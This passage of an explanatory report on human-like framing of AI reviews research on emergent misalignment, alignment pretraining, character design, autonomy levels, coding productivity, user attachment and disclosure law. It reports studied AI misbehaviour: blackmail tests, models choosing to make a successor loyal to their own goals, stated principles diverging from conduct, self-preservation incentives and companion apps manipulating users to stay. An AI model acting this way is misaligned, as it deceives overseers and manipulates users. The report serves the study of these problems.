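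Measured rates of misalignment also depend on the scoring. Gupta and colleagues got rates from 3.7 to 12.9 per cent for the same answers by changing the AI judge and the treatment of borderline scores. They also fine-tuned a small model on nothing worse than unpopular aesthetic preferences, and nearly 6 per cent of its coherent answers counted as misaligned. Some emergent misalignment may therefore be general damage from unusual training, which weakens good behaviour without giving the model a villainous character. But general damage doesn't easily explain why adjusting one feature can increase or reduce the misbehaviour, and both processes may be involved.

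A developer can't assume that a character made from human writing will be good, because that writing includes bad characters as well as good ones. If traits come in groups, a fault that looks purely technical can bring out other bad behaviour. This grouping can also help a developer who trains for good behaviour, as the repair with health advice suggests.

### What models read about AI

Many villains in human writing are machines. If a model learns how an AI assistant behaves partly by reading about AI, stories about treacherous computers could make it more likely to act treacherously itself.

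Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training language models that differed only in the material about AI in their training data. The models were small by current standards, with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) each. The researchers trained one model on an ordinary selection of web text and another on a selection from which they had removed most discussion of AI. They trained two more on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AIs faced important decisions and chose badly (for one model) or well (for the other).

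Tice and colleagues then gave the models 4,174 scenarios and asked which of two actions they would take as an AI assistant. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios but not the rest. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before any training as an assistant.

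| What the model read about AI | Scenarios with similar documents (%) | Other scenarios (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Extra examples of bad behaviour | 51 | 40 |
| Extra examples of good behaviour | 9 | 6 |

Good examples made far more difference than bad ones. The extra bad examples had a small effect on familiar kinds of scenario and none on the others. After assistant training, the model given these bad examples chose the bad action less often than the ordinary model. The benefit of good examples lasted through assistant training. When the prompt also told the assistants to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model given good examples chose the bad action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary model.

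Developers may therefore get more from writing examples of AI behaving well than from trying to remove every portrayal of a hostile robot from the training data. But Tice and colleagues tested whether models chose the better of two written options, which is much easier than behaving well during a long task, and they trained each kind of model only once. Their method also failed to prevent emergent misalignment.

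Anthropic uses a similar approach on its commercial models. Its *Teaching Claude why* reports that training on scenarios very close to a blackmail test reduced blackmail in that test but didn't improve results on a broader assessment. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories about AIs behaving admirably, improved behaviour even in tests that looked nothing like the training material.

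In another experiment, Anthropic trained a model on a small set of chats in which it advised users about ethical dilemmas. This reduced misbehaviour to zero in tests where the model itself faced a dilemma and could use tools to act on it. The Jerusalem Post reports that Claude models have had perfect scores on these tests since Claude Haiku 4.5. These are the company's own results, and a perfect score on a known test doesn't rule out misbehaviour elsewhere.

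Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* that principles learned from documents can be fragile. They trained an open model, GLM-4.5-Air, on 190 million tokens about a fictional charter for trading ships. Under the charter, dispatchers must follow a set of fair rules instead of simply maximising profit. The researchers then gave the model 8,192 examples of dispatchers' decisions that all fitted both the charter and the profit motive. In new cases where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time.

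Baines and colleagues then repeated the experiment, but changed 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, so that the dispatcher chose profit over the charter. The model now followed the charter 13 per cent of the time, down from 90 per cent, although it could still recite the charter and said that it preferred rules to profit. The same thing happened in reverse, but less strongly, to a model that had read about profit-seeking dispatchers.

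They also tested whether a model would follow rules it had only read about. The charter had seven rules, and the later examples demonstrated only five of them. Reading about the charter raised the model's compliance with the other two from 19 to 53 per cent, but it still broke them often. Baines and colleagues say AI companies may use better methods than theirs.

The dispatcher experiment is a good reason not to judge a model's character by interviewing it. People also profess principles they don't follow, but it would be strange if 164 business decisions reversed someone's conduct without changing anything they said about it.

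### A character, or only an assistant

Anthropic has chosen to give its AI a character. The constitution it published for Claude in January 2026 relies more on values and judgement than on fixed rules, partly because the company expects narrow training to affect behaviour more broadly, as it did in the insecure code experiment. For example, if Claude learned to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when that didn't help the user, it might come to see itself as something that cares more about avoiding blame than about them.

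Anthropic also considered an AI with no values of its own that would only conform to outside instructions. One worry is that such an AI would have no ethics to fall back on if it ever stopped conforming. Another is that it would be less human-like, and people have very little experience of alien minds. This is close to Shanahan's argument for familiar minds, but Anthropic applies it to character rather than brain architecture.

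But the constitution also calls Claude a new kind of entity. It says Claude should not assume that memory or continuity mean the same for it as for a person, or model itself on old stories about AI. It also says that, for the current period, Claude should prioritise not undermining human oversight over its own broader ethical judgement. This is a sensible precaution, because Anthropic could have given Claude flawed values without either of them being able to see the flaw. However, the precaution also depends on training, so it could fail in the same way as the charter.

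Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, argued in August 2025 that companies should build AI for people, not to be a person. He worried about what he called "seemingly conscious AI", a system that combines fluent conversation, an empathetic personality and a long memory with claims to have experiences and goals of its own. He thought developers could build one within two or three years using existing techniques, and that many users would then believe it was conscious and campaign for its rights, whether or not it felt anything. He wanted developers to leave out these signs of personhood and have AI present itself only as AI.

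The two policies partly overlap. Suleyman has no objection to a helpful, pleasant assistant, and Anthropic doesn't want Claude to pretend to be human. They differ mainly over how much of a self the assistant should have. Suleyman's reasons are about how people will react to the system, while Anthropic's are partly about how training will affect it.

*Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* argues that if training a model to write insecure code can make it dishonest in general, training it to deny having inner states might make its reports about itself less honest too. This could count against Suleyman's approach, but it assumes that the denial is false, or at least that the model represents it as false, and nobody has established either. A developer could reduce the risk by training the model to say that whether it has inner states is unsettled.

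Suleyman's approach has a safety advantage that doesn't depend on how users react. A system has more reason to protect itself and acquire resources if it has its own goals and a memory that carries them from one job to the next. Leaving out those goals and that memory would reduce this incentive, and a developer could still include honesty and concern for the user. But it would also make the system somewhat less useful, because an assistant often works better when it remembers earlier work.

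## How does the human-like framing shape deployment, users and law?

An AI system with a long memory that can carry out assignments lasting weeks resembles an employee, and many people in the AI industry expect AI to enter the economy in that form. That expectation already affects what companies build. Lawmakers have also begun to write rules for products that imitate people.

### The drop-in remote worker

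Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, described the "drop-in remote worker" in his essay *Situational Awareness*. He compared AI progress to a child growing up, from GPT-2, with roughly the abilities of a preschooler, to GPT-4 four years later, with those of a smart high-school student. He expected another jump of that size by 2027, partly from "unhobbling", or removing limits that keep a model from using its abilities. He argued that with more context, more time to think and full use of a computer, a chatbot would become something a company could employ like a remote worker.

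The word "drop-in" matters most. It means the company would give the system an email account, a login and a manager, and nothing else in the firm would have to change. Makers of humanoid robots say much the same about factories. But the remote worker, like Amodei's smart employee, can do a whole job and does it with little supervision, and a developer can separate these two properties. A firm might want a system that knows as much as its best accountant but can never send a payment. Developers who aim for a replacement worker may add initiative and persistence that such a firm doesn't need.

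### The Turing Trap

Building machines that imitate people may also harm workers. *The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) distinguishes automation, in which a machine does what a worker used to do, from augmentation, in which a machine lets people do things they couldn't do before. An employer will pay more for a worker who digs with a bulldozer than for one who digs with a shovel, because the bulldozer makes each hour of work more valuable. If a machine can dig without an operator, the employer can refuse a pay rise and buy another machine instead.

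Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, extends this argument from wages to power. Much of what a business needs to know is in its employees' heads, which gives them a say in how the business runs. Once a company has that knowledge in software, it can own and copy it. In what he calls the Turing Trap, people whose work nobody needs would then depend on the machines' owners for a share of the wealth and have little bargaining power.

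He also considers imitation a modest ambition. Suppose the mythical inventor Daedalus had built machines to do every job in ancient Greece, from herding sheep to bleeding the sick. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure and pottery, but their health and living standards would still have been far below ours. Most of the value economies have created since then has come from new goods and services. About 60 per cent of workers now have occupations that didn't exist in 1940.

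Even so, Brynjolfsson thinks the incentives favour automation too much. Researchers like to copy human abilities because they know the task is possible. Managers find it easier to swap a machine into a single task and measure the saving than to redesign the business. The American tax system also favours automation. If two companies each make a billion dollars in profit, one with a thousand employees and the other with none, the second pays no payroll tax and no wages to be taxed.

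This is a good warning about incentives but a weaker argument against human likeness itself, because a machine can replace people without resembling them. The automatic telephone exchange had no voice or face, and it took over the operators' work, but a chatty AI tutor might help a nurse learn to read scans. Wages are at risk when a machine can produce the same result more cheaply, however it does so. Human channels matter mainly because they let a firm replace people without first rebuilding its systems.

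Replacing a whole job is harder than replacing a task. Brynjolfsson writes that AI may read mammograms better than a radiologist, but that the job includes 26 other tasks, such as comforting a worried patient. In 2018, he and two colleagues studied 950 occupations and found none in which machine learning could do every task. That study is older than ChatGPT, so the result may well have changed.

### One model, five roles

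A more capable system doesn't have to be given more autonomy. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates autonomy separately from performance and generality. At level 0, people do everything themselves. The table shows the other five levels, with an invented example of a museum that needs labels for an exhibition.

| Role of the AI | What happens at the museum |
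|---|---|
| Tool | A curator writes the labels and uses the AI to check spelling |
| Consultant | The curator asks the AI to summarise research on an object |
| Collaborator | The curator and the AI draft and revise the labels together |
| Expert | The AI leads the work, and the curator comments or does small parts of it |
| Agent | The AI writes the labels and sends them to the printer by itself |

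Better AI makes the later roles possible, but it doesn't determine which role people should choose. That choice depends on the context, including safety, as the Montreal AI Ethics Institute explains in its summary of the framework. The museum might have a model that could do the whole job and still use it only as a consultant, because a false claim about where a statue came from could be expensive.

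The names of the levels show how hard it is to avoid comparing AI with people, since consultants, collaborators and experts are usually human. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) names its levels after the user's role instead: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Here the consultant is the user, whom the agent consults. The paper's running example keeps the model, tools and working environment the same at every level and changes only the user's involvement. The museum could therefore make its system more or less autonomous without buying a different one.

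*Defining AI Agents* (2026), which compares the two scales, notes that Morris and colleagues expect autonomy to rise as capabilities improve. A system's role can still be treated as a choice, as long as nobody assumes that the system must have all the independence it could handle.

### Seventeen times the code

Software development is a good test of the remote-worker picture, because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records of their work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier.

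Demirer and colleagues studied autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types, and two kinds of agent: one that works alongside the developer and one that works alone on an assigned task. The table shows developers' activity after adopting all three kinds of tool, as a multiple of the estimated level without them.

| Activity | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
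| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180 per cent and releases by only 30 per cent, but these figures aren't quite comparable. Agents that work alone can't release software directly, so there is no estimate of their effect on releases, as Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, an article for the MIT Sloan School of Management. Without those agents, commits rose by 140 per cent, so the fairer comparison is between 140 and 30, which is still a large gap.

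Demirer and colleagues attribute it to human bottlenecks. People still have to review the code, combine it with other changes and prepare the release. The results fit an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor substitute for the other. If the two inputs both start at 1 and have equal weight (an assumption made here only to keep the sums simple), this elasticity gives:

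output = (½ × code^(−3) + ½ × human effort^(−3))^(−1/3)

Output rises by about 21 per cent with twice the code and the same human effort. It rises by about 26 per cent with ten times the code, and unlimited code would add almost nothing more.

A drop-in worker would have reviewed and released the software too. On this evidence, developers were using AI more as a very fast contributor to part of the job. But that doesn't show that AI can't do the rest. Whether an agent can release software depends partly on permission, which a company can change. A release with far more improvements than before also still counts as one release.

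The study has other limits. Demirer and colleagues measure software quality only indirectly, and their data leave out most software that companies write for their own use. They don't measure whether employers hired fewer programmers, so their results can't confirm or refute Brynjolfsson's fears about wages. They also warn that other occupations may differ, since software is the most advanced use of generative AI so far.

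A study of four app marketplaces found a broad increase in new apps from mid-2025, but no rise in total use of new apps in their first three months. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. Total use might not have risen if thousands of newly hired human programmers had written the extra apps either, so this is weak evidence about whether AI can do a programmer's job.

Eastwood reports that Demirer advises companies to make teams smaller and move people or money to the later stages where work piles up. A company that does this reorganises around AI instead of using it to fill a vacant job. Brynjolfsson makes a similar point about Amazon. Robot cashiers in ordinary bookshops would have saved some money, but Amazon created much more value by changing how people find and buy books.

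### What human-like cues do to users

Companies also choose how human their systems seem. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reviews the effects of this choice and concludes that few studies directly manipulate anthropomorphic framing. Much of the evidence comes from short experiments or one-time surveys, so it is hard to tell how much difference the framing itself makes.

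Experiments that do vary the cues have mixed results. Cohn and colleagues tested a system that called itself either "I" or "the system". Saying "I" didn't make it seem more human overall, and it had limited, sometimes opposite effects on how accurate or risky people thought the answers were. Araujo gave a chatbot a human name, informal language and a more personal style. People found it more human-like than a machine-like version, but the experiment can't show which cue was responsible.

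Park and colleagues found that empathetic language made a chatbot seem more human when it openly presented itself as a chatbot, but not when it had a human name. Perhaps the name had already made it seem human. Freire and colleagues report the direction of these effects but not their size, so a designer can't use their findings to estimate how much trust a name or a kind word adds.

A robot experiment came closer to measuring influence. People estimated the number of jelly beans in a jar while NAO, a small humanoid robot, tried to change their answers. *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (Babel, Saunderson and Rismani, 2026) reports that NAO was significantly more persuasive when it said that using its guess would make it happy than when it cited its computer vision system. But some people may have changed their answers to humour the robot, without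 believing its guess.

People's trust in a chatbot's advice may depend more on how competent it seems than on whether it seems to have feelings. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming found that people who credited ChatGPT with more knowledge, memory and reasoning were more likely to accept its advice, while those who credited it with emotions were, if anything, slightly less likely to. The study measured beliefs that people already had, so those beliefs may not have caused the trust.

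People can also rely too much on AI for reasons unrelated to its manner. In three experiments, Shaw and Nave gave 1,372 people reasoning problems and the option of consulting an AI assistant, and varied whether the assistant was right. Accurate advice improved people's scores, while faulty advice lowered them below the scores of people with no AI. Consulting the assistant raised people's confidence even when it led them to a wrong answer. Shaw and Nave didn't test whether a more human-like assistant would have made this overreliance worse.

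The evidence on users' attachment to chatbots is mostly observational. During early tests of GPT-4o's voice mode, OpenAI researchers noticed users saying things like "This is our last day together". Laestadius and colleagues read 582 posts about mental health from a Reddit forum for Replika, a companion chatbot. Some users felt obliged to look after the chatbot's supposed needs, occasionally before their own. People chose to write these posts, so we can't tell from them how common such feelings are.

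Zhang and colleagues studied 1,131 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters. Those who used it for companionship tended to have lower well-being, particularly if they used it intensively or revealed a lot about themselves. But people who are already lonely may be more likely to seek companionship from AI.

After week-long programming workshops, students thought Amazon's voice assistant Alexa was more intelligent and felt closer to it. This suggests that learning how the technology works doesn't necessarily make people feel more distant from it.

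### Interfaces that don't imitate a person

Most designers have chosen a chat window as the way people reach an AI. Cheng and Murthy (2026) point out in *Beyond Anthropomorphism* that people chat with language models much as they text their friends. The user and the system take turns, and blinking dots make computation look like thinking. In January 2026, Claude's notice that it was an AI and could make mistakes was in the smallest type on the screen.

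One of their alternatives is Be the Beat, a boombox that uses a language-model-based music system to create music to suit the user's dancing. Because the user dances instead of talking, there is no conversation in which to imagine a partner. Another, TalkTuner, keeps the chat but adds a dashboard that shows what the model has inferred about the user.

So and colleagues use the term "anti-anthropomorphic" for designs that emphasise the machine. They also propose hyper-anthropomorphic designs, which exaggerate human likeness until it becomes uncomfortable. Eyecam, for example, is a webcam in silicone flesh that moves and blinks like an eye. They also imagine a chatbot that acts like an employee who claps loudly after everything the user types, which would make chatbots' usual flattery hard to miss.

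So and colleagues offer these ideas to provoke designers and leave testing on users to future work. The ideas also address different problems. Representing a model as a fire, for example, is meant to draw attention to its environmental impact, and wouldn't help anyone notice a wrong answer. TalkTuner seems more useful for that, because a user who sees that the model has misjudged her can take that into account. Chat also has advantages, since nearly everyone already knows how to use it.

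Following Suleyman's advice to leave out signs of personhood requires deciding which signs count. Babel and colleagues offer a scale based on a system's claims about itself.

| Level | What the system claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No human likeness | A silent robot vacuum cleaner |
| 1 | Human likeness, with reminders that it is a machine | A talking assistant that says it is just a robot |
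| 2 | Human likeness and agency | An exercise coach that says "I believe in you!" |
| 3 | Human likeness, agency and a self | A vacuum cleaner that says "I love to vacuum!" |

They think level 1 should be the standard for most products. Replika, which tells users it loves and misses them, is at level 3. They would permit level 3 only in rare cases and with the user's informed consent, for example to keep a suicidal person talking until human help arrives.

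The scale usefully separates a friendly voice from a claim to have feelings. But Babel and colleagues also treat claims to agency as deceptive, and such claims can be true. If a coding system writes "I'll run the tests next" and then runs them, it has accurately described its next action. Telling users that the system is only a machine might make them less careful about what it can do. Freire and colleagues suggest the term "agentic tool", which conveys that a system can act with some independence but doesn't imply that it has human intentions or moral responsibility.

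### What the law regulates

The EU's AI Act has a disclosure duty that concerns how an AI appears to people. Providers must make sure people know when they are dealing directly with an AI, unless this is clear from the context. Freire and colleagues explain that providers must give this information explicitly at the start of the interaction.

California's companion-chatbot law also considers whether a chatbot seems human, but it applies only to products that offer a certain kind of relationship. Operators must give a clear notice if a person could mistake the chatbot for a human, and must repeat the notice for minors. New York requires operators of AI companions to tell users that they aren't communicating with a human at the start of an interaction (no more than once a day) and every three hours during continued use.

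China's rules on human-like AI interaction services took effect on 15 July 2026. The internet regulator's December 2025 draft covered services that simulate a human personality and interact with users emotionally. It also required providers to intervene when users showed signs of addiction, which regulates the relationship between user and service more directly than a notice does.

None of these duties depends on how capable the system is, although other parts of the EU Act set extra requirements for the most powerful models. An advanced system that runs a warehouse and talks to nobody wouldn't have to disclose anything, while a simple chatbot that offers friendship would. This makes sense if the aim is to protect users from false beliefs and unhealthy attachment, but it does little about the danger of a capable system that acts badly without pretending to be a person.

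Disclosure also offers only limited protection against attachment. People may keep responding to a chatbot as if it were human even when they know it isn't, and a chatbot can disclose that it is an AI while still claiming feelings, as in "I'm an AI, and I missed you." The EU Act separately bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour, and Babel and colleagues think a system that claims a self may already break that rule.

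De Freitas and colleagues found that some companion apps respond to a user's goodbye with manipulative messages meant to prolong the conversation. One app, Flourish, didn't do this, so companies can choose to offer AI companionship without it. A ban on such messages would address the problem more directly than another reminder every three hours.

### When the software is a colleague

Describing software as a colleague can affect who gets the blame when it causes harm. According to Freire and colleagues, an experiment by Petersen and Almor found that presenting an AI as an agent rather than an instrument changes how people divide responsibility between the system and its creators. Freire and colleagues worry that a phrase like "the AI decided" hides the people who designed the system, bought it and set its limits.

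The law generally holds people and organisations responsible for what AI systems do, and giving a system a human job title doesn't change that. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a customer who had relied on wrong information about bereavement fares from the airline's website chatbot. The airline had argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this.

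Presenting AI as a member of staff can obscure who is responsible for its mistakes within a company. Suppose a manufacturer lists an AI buyer called Sam on its staff page, and Sam orders 10,000 valves instead of 1,000. The supplier would bill the manufacturer whether Sam was a person or software. The manufacturer could discipline a human buyer, but the software has no wages or reputation to lose. Calling Sam a colleague doesn't make it accountable for the mistake, and may distract attention from the manager who let it place such large orders.

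The user's role on the autonomy scale helps identify who is responsible for a mistake. A purchasing manager who approves every order should have noticed the extra zero. If she only observes, the responsibility lies more with whoever decided that orders didn't need approval. But a company can appoint an approver who has no real chance to check anything. A manager who receives 500 orders an hour has about seven seconds for each, and the person who set that pace deserves more of the blame than she does.
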